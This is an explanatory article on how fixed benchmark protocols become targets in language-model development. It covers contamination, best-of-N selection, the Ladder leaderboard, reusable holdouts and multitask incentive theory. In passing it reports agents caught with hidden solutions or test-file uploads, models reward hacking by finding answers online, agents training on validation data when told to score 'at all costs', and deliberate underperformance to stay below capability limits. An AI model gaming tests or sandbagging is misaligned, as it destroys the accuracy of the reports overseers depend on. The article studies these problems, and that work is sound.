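# How fixed evaluation protocols become design targets for AI models

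## What an evaluation protocol fixes, and how it comes to steer development

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, measure them with benchmarks, as do outsiders who want to compare them. A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Every published score also depends on an evaluation protocol, which is everything that determines how the score is produced, from the wording of the questions to the averaging of repeated attempts. Evaluators hold the protocol constant so that scores are comparable across models, but developers can prepare for a test that stays the same. When they consider the score in choosing training data, training methods or which version to release, it becomes a design target. The score may then rise by more than the ability it is meant to measure, and the excess is called score inflation.

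### The parts of a protocol

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. Each comes from an "issue", a bug report or feature request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write the fix itself. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on which that research group documents its own runs of the benchmark, gives these settings:

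- Questions: 484 of the 500 tasks, because 16 do not run reliably on Epoch's machines.
- Prompt: a short text with the issue, the available tools, the budget and an instruction not to modify the project's tests.
- Scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions: a plain loop in which the model takes one action, sees the result and acts again.
- Budget: 2 million tokens (word fragments) of new reading and writing, plus 20 million of re-reading.
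- Environment: a bare Linux container without network access or later project history, so that the model cannot look up the human fix.
- Grader: unit tests, small programs that check whether the repaired code behaves as it should.

A protocol must also specify how many times the model attempts each task and how to combine the results into one score. *Submit to a leaderboard*, a set of rules for benchmarks that run on the Harbor software, typically requires at least five attempts per task.

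Some of these choices barely affect scores. Epoch AI estimates that leaving out the 16 tasks would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on one public leaderboard, and the omission could never shift a score by more than 3.2 percentage points. The scaffold matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching it changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. The effect of prompt wording falls in between. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) gave models three multiple-choice tests with harmless variations in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a question. The standard deviation of a model's score across these variants ranged from 0.63 to 2.63, so the most sensitive model varied about four times as much as the least sensitive.

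When a model attempts each task only once, its score depends partly on chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

The computing resources a protocol allows also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that one Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with uncapped resources than under strict limits. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Resources matter partly because some models begin a task by installing large software libraries. Under a tight limit, these models run out of memory before they start writing the solution, while a model that works out the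 mathematics from scratch can still finish.

The grader deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix under any other name fails. That share of 138 is 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote correct code but could not guess such details would probably stall somewhere near 84%. Graders err in the other direction as well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of three of the twelve projects to review AI-written fixes, and the title of the resulting study gives the finding: METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing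 PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.)

Even the rule for counting results can change a score by several points. Claude Fable 5.1 refuses some tasks that touch on biology or computer security, so Vals AI let older Claude models take over when it did (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with that help and 79.03% when Vals AI counted every assisted task as a failure.

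Song and colleagues express the general point in a formula. Let c(m, x; π) be the probability that model m gets task x right under protocol π. The model's capability in use is then an average over tasks and over all the reasonable protocols that users might apply:

Cap(m) = E_π E_x [ c(m, x; π) ]

A leaderboard reports only the inner average, at one protocol π₀. Two models can tie at π₀ and differ at every other protocol. A developer can raise the value at π₀ without changing the wider average.

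### Where scores enter the making of a model

Developers begin making a language model with pretraining, in which a large neural network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A full run is expensive, so they first try out data mixtures and settings on small models and use test scores to choose among them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using one suite of benchmarks for decisions on small models and another for the final pretraining run and the "midtraining" that follows it. The whole collection has 43 tasks, with more than four times as many benchmarks as for the previous Olmo. The developers kept four further benchmarks out of these decisions to check for overfitting, which here means making choices that suit only the particular tests.

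Later training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer shows it good answers, trains it on human preferences, and applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker rewards the successes, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. When the checker is automatic, as with a mathematics answer or a unit test, developers call the rewards verifiable. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became "the de facto new major stage" of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

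It also brought tests and training much closer together. A benchmark with an automatic grader already has the form of a reinforcement-learning task, and a developer can build thousands more like it. Karpathy (2025) says in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that lab teams "inevitably" build training environments close to the benchmarks. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave a milder account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever said that researchers want great evaluation results at release and ask what training would help, often without meaning to aim at the test. Both accounts are insiders' impressions and are not backed by measurements.

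Developers also use test scores to help choose among the versions of a model saved during training. At release, they use the scores as advertising. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, for instance, has a table comparing benchmark results with those of rival models. Work on the next model then begins, usually with many of the same benchmarks.

### Four routes from test to model

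Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix for one SWE-bench issue, including the method name and the new condition in it, when given a few words from the issue. OpenAI found similar signs of contamination in every leading model it examined, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Deliberately adding a known test to the training data would be cheating, but contamination can also happen unintentionally, because the projects used in SWE-bench are public and AI developers train on public code.

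Training on the test task means training on material of the same kind as the test, but not on the test questions themselves. For example, a developer might gather thousands of other GitHub issues and reward the model for passing their unit tests. This breaks no rule, but it can inflate the score. The higher score reflects real improvement if the model gets better at repairing software in general, but much of the gain is inflation if it improves only on short Python issues with ready-made tests.

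A benchmark can steer development through selection alone, without any special training. A laboratory with ten candidate models releases the one with the highest benchmark score. This is normal practice, not cheating, but the chosen model's score will tend to reflect luck as well as quality.

Developers can fit the prompt or scaffold to an evaluation without changing the model, for example by rewriting the instructions of an agent (a model together with its scaffold) until its score goes up. This is honest engineering if users get the same scaffold, but it becomes cheating when the scaffold contains answers. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* reports one agent with encrypted solutions stored inside its program file and another whose setup uploaded the test files for each task. The maintainers removed both. They distinguish this from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a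 loophole by itself, for example by finding the solution online, and they score such attempts as zero.

Training can also build the gains from a scaffold into the model. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 notes that a test that a few lines of prompting can beat is "one step of context distillation away" from irrelevance. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a given prompt as it would with it.

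### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists described the general pattern long before language models. Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Donald Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". School testing is the classic case. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later; *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin in 1996 to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart's remark is about the measure becoming uninformative, while Campbell's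 also covers damage to the activity being measured. In AI, that damage would be research effort drifting towards whatever the tests contain.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts anything that meets a threshold c, so that M ≥ c.

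In the regressional variant, M = G + noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for favourable noise. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly the smallest that Bjarnason and colleagues found for single runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 2.3 points above the models' true level. This happens with any imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to handle, because an evaluator who knows the size of the noise can adjust high scores downward to correct for it.

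The extremal variant appears when M goes so high that its old relation to G no longer holds. In 2020, for example, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a higher score meant more knowledge. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Beyond roughly 93%, a model gains points by agreeing with a faulty answer key.

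Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on the system rather than only selecting within it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who drills general test-taking skills. The pupils do better, but their results on two different tests agree less well than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI counterpart. Suppose good answers tend to be long because they are informative, and an automatic judge has learned to reward length. A model trained against this judge will write longer answers that are no better.

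In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own goals. When the regulator rewards a metric, that party adds the metric to its goals and looks for the easiest way to raise it. A leaderboard's rewards are prestige and customers, and the encrypted solutions on Terminal-Bench were one response to them.

The amount of damage depends on how the error between score and ability is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation, M = G + error. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is weak, and higher scores still go with higher ability, though ability rises by less than the score does. If extreme errors are common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal, higher scores go with lower ability among the top scorers. Leaked answers might produce errors of that kind, because they can raise one model's score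 a lot and leave another's unchanged.

### A score to beat and a limit to stay under

All the pressures described so far push scores up. But when a rule or agreement forbids developers to exceed a certain score, they gain by scoring lower. Developers can face both pressures on the same kind of test. For example, they routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when launching models, while OpenAI also tracked the capability those scores measure under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

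If the regulator in Manheim and Garrabrant's model accepts only scores at or below a limit (M ≤ c), noise has the opposite effect. Models that happened to test badly are over-represented among those that pass, so the true ability of passing models tends to lie above their scores. A developer can still select among versions, by submitting the one that tested lowest, and can still fit the scaffold, by giving the model poor tools. Contamination now hurts the developer by raising the score, which gives the developer a reason to remove test questions from the training data. Raising a score above a model's real ability takes leaked answers or targeted training, whereas getting a capable model to fail is easy. Under a limit, it therefore matters much more who controls elicitation (the methods an evaluator uses to get a model to show what it can do) and whether it is pinned, meaning fixed in advance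 and the same for every model.

### The case for fixed public tests, and the case against

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, credit public benchmarks with giving researchers shared goals and coordinating their work. Fixed rules also keep comparisons fair. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes a submission that seemed to qualify for first place but had allowed 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks have a five-minute limit. The maintainers withheld the score until the company reran its agent under the proper limits, and the agent still came first.

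Without a common protocol, the ranking of two models can depend on the set-ups used to test them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, each using its own set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested both models on one simple scaffold, and the order reversed, with GPT-5.4 at 50.5% and Opus at 56.7%. The common scaffold may itself suit one model better, since GPT-5.4 reached 54.7% with OpenAI's own tool. But readers of the two companies' announcements could not tell how much the set-ups had affected the scores.

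Karpathy wrote of a "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks in 2025". In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, eighteen months after publishing it, because it judged that gains increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Broken tasks are a separate problem from a benchmark's decay because they were there from the start. They began to matter when models had solved most of the other tasks.

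Some benchmark builders now try to keep the advantages of both. Truong and colleagues propose hiding a test's questions but publishing what it measures and the evidence that it does so. Terminal-Bench's maintainers revise the benchmark continuously. Version 4.0 dropped eight tasks, two of them because every model in the latest generation solved them every time and two because solutions had become public. Users can see from the version number whether a change requires new runs, only new grading, or neither.

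Much of the disagreement arises because people want to compare models over different periods. A common protocol is hard to do without when ranking models released in the same month, as the reversal on SWE-Bench Pro shows. A claim that models have improved over two years is more open to doubt, because developers have had those two years to train, select and tune models with the test in mind.

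## Statistical theory: reusing one test across many retrained models

The questions in a benchmark are a sample. A coding model will face far more bugs than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and its true accuracy is its success rate on the whole population from which the questions were drawn. If nobody consulted the test while building the model, the model is independent of the questions and its score is an unbiased estimate of that rate, meaning it is right on average. Once a developer acts on a score, the next model depends partly on which questions were in the sample, so its score may be biased and the ordinary confidence interval no longer applies. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes this point about any holdout set, meaning data set aside for checking a model. The problem arises even if the questions stay secret and no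 model trains on them, because the scores contain information about the questions.

### Picking the best of several versions

Take a test with n = 500 questions and a model with a true accuracy of p = 70%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 2 percentage points.

Suppose a developer trains 27 versions, all with a true accuracy of 70% and with unrelated mistakes, and releases the one with the highest score. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer should expect to report about 74% for a 70% model. Averaging several runs of each version would remove only part of the excess, because it reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck of which questions are in the test. A developer who has to stay under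 a limit can instead release the lowest-scoring version, which will score about 66% on average.

The excess grows slowly, roughly as the square root of log N for N versions, so doubling it from 4 points to 8 would take nearly 20,000 versions. When the versions differ in true accuracy, selection also tends to pick a better one. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points as well, the winner would score nearly 6 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would reflect higher true accuracy.

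Real versions of a model gain less from luck than this, because they tend to get the same questions right and wrong. An easy sample raises all their scores together, so only the questions on which they disagree affect which version wins. If the versions are equally good and any two disagree (one right, the other wrong) on a share d of the n questions, the standard error that matters for selection is √(d/2n). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers agreed (both right or both wrong) on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. With 85% agreement, the best of 27 versions on the 500-question test would score about 2.4 points too high instead of 4. With 95% agreement, which seems more plausible for versions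 of one model, the excess falls to 1.4 points.

### When later models build on earlier scores

Suppose a developer scores k models on one test of n questions. If the developer fixes all k models before seeing any score, the largest error among the k scores is on the order of √((log k)/n). Under adaptive reuse, where later models may depend on earlier scores, the worst case is far larger, on the order of √(k/n).

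*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates the difference with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The test consists of yes/no questions with hidden answers, and the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

1. The attacker fills in k answer sheets by flipping coins.
2. The attacker submits them all and notes the scores.
3. The attacker throws away every sheet that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the remaining sheets, and submits the result as the final entry.

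On a 500-question test, the sheets that survive step 3 are right about 51.8% of the time on average. One such sheet is worthless. But all of them lean slightly towards the correct answers to these particular questions, and the vote adds the leanings together. The expected scores are roughly as follows, for an attacker whose true accuracy is 50% throughout:

| Coin-flip sheets submitted (k) | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
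|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 60% |
| 500 | 57% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 58% | 87% |

The middle column shows best-of-N selection, and its values barely change. The attack in the right-hand column needs only one adaptive step, the final vote. Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a test with 12,000 answers, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. They reported scores to five decimal places, as the competition platform Kaggle did. The final entry's leaderboard score became strongly biased, but the entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers.

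Steps 3 and 4 resemble accepted practice in model development, although AI laboratories don't submit coin flips. A team tries many changes to the data and training settings, keeps those that raised the score, and combines them in the next model. Some of the changes it keeps will have raised the score by luck.

### Monthly releases compared with one a year

Suppose two developers use the same 500 questions to choose each release from 20 versions. A developer that releases a model once a year looks at 20 scores a year, and one that releases monthly looks at 240.

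Releasing monthly instead of yearly does little harm if each month's versions are trained afresh, make unrelated mistakes and are developed without using earlier scores. Each release, monthly or yearly, scores about 3.8 points too high on average, so the excess cancels on average when comparing consecutive releases. Only the year's best score is inflated further, with the highest of 240 scores about 5.8 points too high if there is no real progress.

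Lucky gains accumulate if each month's versions are small modifications of the previous month's release. Suppose each modification randomly changes whether the model is right on 5% of questions but leaves its true accuracy at 70%. If the developer tries 20 modifications a month, the best of the first 20 will score about 1.8 points too high. The next month's versions start from that winner and keep most of its lucky gain, because 95% of its results stay the same. After twelve months the excess is about 11 points, compared with 2.7 if the developer had tried all 240 modifications on the original model. Both approaches use the test 240 times, so the difference comes entirely from building on earlier winners.

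That statistical model assumes that changes are useless and that each retrained model inherits all of its predecessor's luck on the test. Real development should do much better. A developer who continues training last month's model passes on most of its luck, while one who retrains from scratch passes on only the part that comes from the choice of data and settings. Some changes are also real improvements, and these often beat the lucky ones.

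Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, ran something close to this process. A small language model proposed up to eight modifications per round to a program that classifies forest types, and the system adopted whichever gained most on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. After 200 rounds, the program had improved by 7.04 points on 50,000 separate examples, and the reused set overstated the gain by only 0.43 points. For comparison, with up to k = 1,600 candidates and n = 2,000 examples, √(k/n) is about 89 points and √(log k/n) about 6, ignoring constants. The individual decisions were less reliable than the total, since nearly 20% of the adopted changes did not improve the program. Increasing the reused set to 10,000 examples reduced the overstatement to 0.15 points but hardly changed the number of false adoptions.

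Retraining also brings in new training data, which can raise a model's score even if its developer never looked at a test result. A newer crawl of the web will contain more forum threads, papers and solution files about a popular benchmark. Suppose the crawl includes the answers to a tenth of the questions and the model learns them all. A model that would otherwise score 70% would have missed 30% of those questions, so it gains 3 points. A larger test does not reduce this gain if a tenth of it still leaks, whereas the gain from selecting a model that scored well by luck shrinks as n grows.

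More frequent releases bring leaked material in earlier, but not necessarily more of it. A yearly model trained in December can learn from the same web pages as the twelfth monthly model. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, point out that companies train on their users' prompts, which can include test questions. Frequent releases might therefore add to the leak, because each one gives outsiders a reason to send the questions again. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, recommend treating a test as leaked once someone posts it online or sends it to a model. They consider leakage a bigger problem than overfitting from reuse. They work or have worked at Kaggle, so they have an interest in competitions, but they also have more than a decade of leaks to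 draw on.

A developer could measure the effects of selection and leakage separately by randomly splitting a public test into two halves and choosing among versions using only the first. Both halves are equally exposed on the web, so the amount by which the winner scores higher on the first half than on the second estimates the effect of selection. Any drop in its score from the second half to newly written questions of equal difficulty would estimate the effect of leakage. In practice, it is hard to make the new questions equally difficult.

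### The Ladder

Adaptive reuse does harm because each score tells the developer a little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt therefore propose a leaderboard that reveals less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps the best published score so far and a step size η, and treats each new submission as follows:

1. It computes the submission's score on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the published best by more than η, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
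3. Otherwise it publishes the old best again, and the developer learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements. The developer learns only when each improvement occurred and at what value. Few such histories are possible, so the developer can arrive at only a limited number of different models, and the ordinary non-adaptive mathematics applies to all of them together. With a suitable η, the published best is within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best with high probability, whatever the developer's strategy. No leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap between these bounds with a randomised version whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3).

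These guarantees are weak at the size of many AI benchmarks. For 500 questions and 240 submissions, the theorem limits the error, with 95% confidence, to about 43 points. With 50,000 questions, the limit is about 9 points. The Ladder algorithm does far better in practice than the theorem guarantees. When Blum and Hardt ran their attack against it, the bias stayed about as small as that of best-of-k selection. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the Ladder's ranking was nearly identical to the original.

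For that work they used a variant that calculates the step size from the differences between two submissions on individual questions. On a 500-question test, a new version that disagreed with the old one on 5% of questions would have to score about 1 point higher.

Developers seem to lose little when they can't see full scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, from image recognition to language modelling. Some agents saw full scores, while others saw a single bit per attempt, "improved" or "not improved". On separate test data, the models from the single-bit agents did as well as the others or slightly better on all eight tasks.

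Sun and colleagues took the same idea further. Their method reveals only which change the system adopted, and it requires stronger evidence as rounds and adoptions accumulate. In their experiment, the system with this safeguard adopted 3.2 changes per run, none of them false, compared with 13 without it. The final program improved by 7.02 points, almost exactly as much as without the safeguard.

### The reusable holdout

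The Ladder tracks only the best model. Dwork and colleagues wanted to answer questions about any model, good or bad. In their algorithm, Thresholdout, the developer has free use of a training set, while the algorithm alone has access to a holdout set from the same population. The algorithm also has a tolerance T, for example 1 point, and a budget B. For each model that the developer asks about, it does the following:

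1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the model has overfitted to the training set. The algorithm returns the holdout score with noise added, and reduces B by one.
4. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

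The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about confidential records. It hides the influence of any single holdout example, so a developer cannot tune a model to individual examples. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the holdout set's size, n, as long as the number of detected failures grows more slowly than n². But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries if they can be of any kind.

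The holdout sizes required by the proof are again very large. For 240 queries, an error of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of a single failure, the theorem requires about six million holdout examples. The constants in the proof are generous, so a much smaller set would probably be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee this accuracy for a 500-question benchmark.

### When developers hold the questions

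The Ladder and the reusable holdout both need a gatekeeper who alone can compute scores and who controls what the developer learns. A public benchmark has no gatekeeper, because the developer has the questions and the grader, can run them thousands of times on its own computers, and can read every failed answer. A website that applied the Ladder to the published scores would change only what the public sees. The reusable holdout is also harder to apply because a language model's training text is not a sample of graded benchmark questions. The developer would need a separate set of practice questions like those in the benchmark, or some other advance estimate of the score.

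A laboratory could give the questions to a team that reports only "better" or "not better" to the people who train the models. The mathematics would then apply to that laboratory's choices, but it would not protect against answers that had already reached the training data. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own experiments, because single-bit feedback cannot stop a model from using what it memorised of the test during pretraining.

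A leaderboard with secret questions still has to allow for participants who hold several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a test size for the Ladder that grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so a company with ten accounts could require a test ten times as large.

### How far ordinary developers are from the worst case

The main objection to this worst-case analysis is that developers do not behave like the attacker with the coin-flip sheets. Re-tests of image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions have found much less overfitting than the worst case allows. One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers who use a test only to see whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect following the Ladder voluntarily.

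That explanation fits a benchmark with a single score better than one with a separate score for each skill. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) let users weight several criteria as they like, so many models can count as "best". Each new winner reveals something about the test. When the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the required test size grows as √k instead of log k, matching the rate for unrestricted adaptive queries.

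Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using a method similar to the coin-flip attack. They built thousands of systems that sent each question at random to one of two models, then combined the systems that had done well. When the leaderboard revealed per-task results for every system that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the final system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. They leave open how often normal development comes close to this.

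Similarity between models is the other main defence. By a standard calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to score 257,397 models to within 1 point with 95% confidence, provided the developers choose all the models in advance. Mania and colleagues calculate that 85% agreement between models raises that number roughly fourfold. They also found high agreement among models from an automated search that used earlier results to choose later candidates. Their evidence covers only image classifiers, and a 500-question test has a hundredth as many items as ImageNet's validation set. Versions of the same language model probably agree at least as much as the image classifiers did, but this still needs to be measured.

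Overfitting may also matter less for rankings than for absolute scores. If all developers tune on the test about equally, their models' scores rise together and the ranking can stay the same. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes such tuning as common practice and notes that no earlier study had isolated its effect when every competing model is tuned this way.

Bertran and colleagues offer the more general explanation that good methods can be described briefly. They summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation data, the examples used for scoring. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular test questions. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples in most tasks,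 and the agents could not open them.

When the researchers did give agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs", the agents began training on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Fresh agents working from a 128-token summary failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64.

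## Economic theory: what developers do when they know the test

When a developer picks the best-scoring of many versions of a model, luck inflates the score, but a large enough test would make that luck negligible. Economists have studied a problem that adding questions would not remove. Even if a benchmark measured its own tasks perfectly, a developer with limited staff, data and computing power would have a reason to devote them to those tasks and neglect others that users need just as much.

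### Effort goes where it pays

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the standard model of this problem. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker decides how much effort to put into each, at a personal cost that depends on the total, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The bonus may make teachers work harder, but it also shifts effort from creative thinking, which standardised exams do not measure, to the basic skills being tested.

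Suppose an AI developer has 100 units of effort to divide between two tasks that users value equally. A benchmark tests one of them, repairing short bugs, but not the other, maintaining large programs. Ability at each task is 10 × √effort, so returns diminish. The developer maximises w × (ability at bug repair) + (1 − w) × (ability at maintenance), where w is larger the more its customers and investors go by the benchmark. The best split puts (w/(1 − w))² times as much effort into the tested task as into the untested one:

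| Weight on the tested task (w) | Effort, tested / untested | Benchmark score | Untested ability | Average for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 / 50 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| 75% | 90 / 10 | 95 | 32 | 63 |
| 100% | 100 / 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

When w rises from 50% to 75%, the score goes up by 24 points while the average ability that users get goes down by about 7. No question has leaked, and the score accurately measures bug repair.

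The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If half of the effort spent on bug repair also improved maintenance, a developer that put everything into bug repair would score 100 on bug repair and 71 on maintenance. No other split would give users a higher average, so the benchmark would do no harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise find that the bonus should be larger when work on the measured task makes the other task easier.

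They also show that the best contract may contain no bonus at all. In their model, if people do some work without a bonus, and the job is worthless when they neglect the part nobody can measure, any bonus does harm. They argue that this is why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do. Benchmark designers cannot remove the bonus. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Incentives* that the rewards for a high rank, such as attention and reputation, are outside the designer's control. The designer can still choose what to test and how much to reveal.

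In the multitask model, the employer would sometimes ideally penalise measured performance, because it takes effort away from something more valuable. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a penalty is useless if the worker can lower measured performance without effort. A developer that has to keep a score under a limit is in nearly the same position, since making a capable model do badly takes little effort.

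### When announcing the questions helps

Keeping a test secret to stop developers from preparing only for it can backfire. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) shows why with a comparison to traffic police. If a city has few police and drivers do not know where they are, the risk of a fine on any given mile is small, and drivers may speed everywhere. If the city announces which miles are patrolled, drivers at least slow down there. With many police, secrecy works better because drivers obey the speed limit on every road.

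An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), has the algebra for exams. There are n topics and m questions, learning a topic costs the student V, and failing a question costs K. If the examiner announces the questions, the student learns those m topics as long as V < K. If the examiner keeps them secret, skipping a topic has an expected cost of (m/n)K. The student then learns everything if V is below that figure and nothing if V is above it. Announcing is therefore better when

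(m/n)K < V < K.

Suppose an exam has 10 questions, each on a different topic drawn at random from 100, and each question a student can't answer carries a penalty equal to 50 hours of study. If the questions are secret, the expected penalty for skipping a topic is 5 hours. A student who needs 3 hours per topic will then learn all 100 topics, but only the 10 tested ones if the examiner announces the questions. A student who needs 20 hours per topic will learn nothing if the questions are secret and the 10 tested topics if they are announced.

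The slower student would learn most if the examiner compromised and announced that the ten questions would come from a list of 24 topics. The average penalty for skipping a listed topic would then be about 21 hours, so the student would learn all 24. The California Highway Patrol did something similar on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced that it would check for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

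For AI, V is the cost of building a capability. A large laboratory can probably generate training data for one more programming language cheaply, so a secret test would push it to cover many. A spoken language with little written text is expensive to cover, and developers may ignore it unless a benchmark includes it. The analogy with spelling fails for individual questions, because a model that memorises the answer to an announced question gains almost nothing, whereas a child who learns an announced word has still learned a word. Lazear's argument therefore supports announcing the topics of an AI test, but not its questions.

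### Hiding the weights

An evaluator that can measure every task still has to decide how much each one counts. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies whether the evaluator should publish those weights. In the paper's model, a worker has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. Suppose improving a model's coding costs one developer 10% less than improving its safety, and a leaderboard publishes equal weights for both. In the paper's model, the developer puts all its effort into coding, because the same effort always earns more there. The evaluator cannot correct this by giving more weight to the harder task, because it does not know which task is harder for each developer. Ederer and colleagues prove that even offering a menu of published linear schemes cannot get both kinds of worker to work on both tasks.

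Their alternative is to announce two sets of weights, one favouring each task, and toss a coin after the work is done to choose between them. A worker who dislikes risk then spreads effort over both tasks as insurance. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would prepare every part of a subject if they did not know which part the examiners would test.

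Hiding the weights costs the employer money, because the worker has to be paid for bearing the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme is better if the employer already knows the worker's costs, if the worker is not averse enough to risk, or if the employer does not much need balanced effort. Hiding the weights is better when the worker's private preference between the tasks is slight. It is also better when the worker is very averse to risk and performance measures are accurate, or when the errors in the two measures are strongly correlated.

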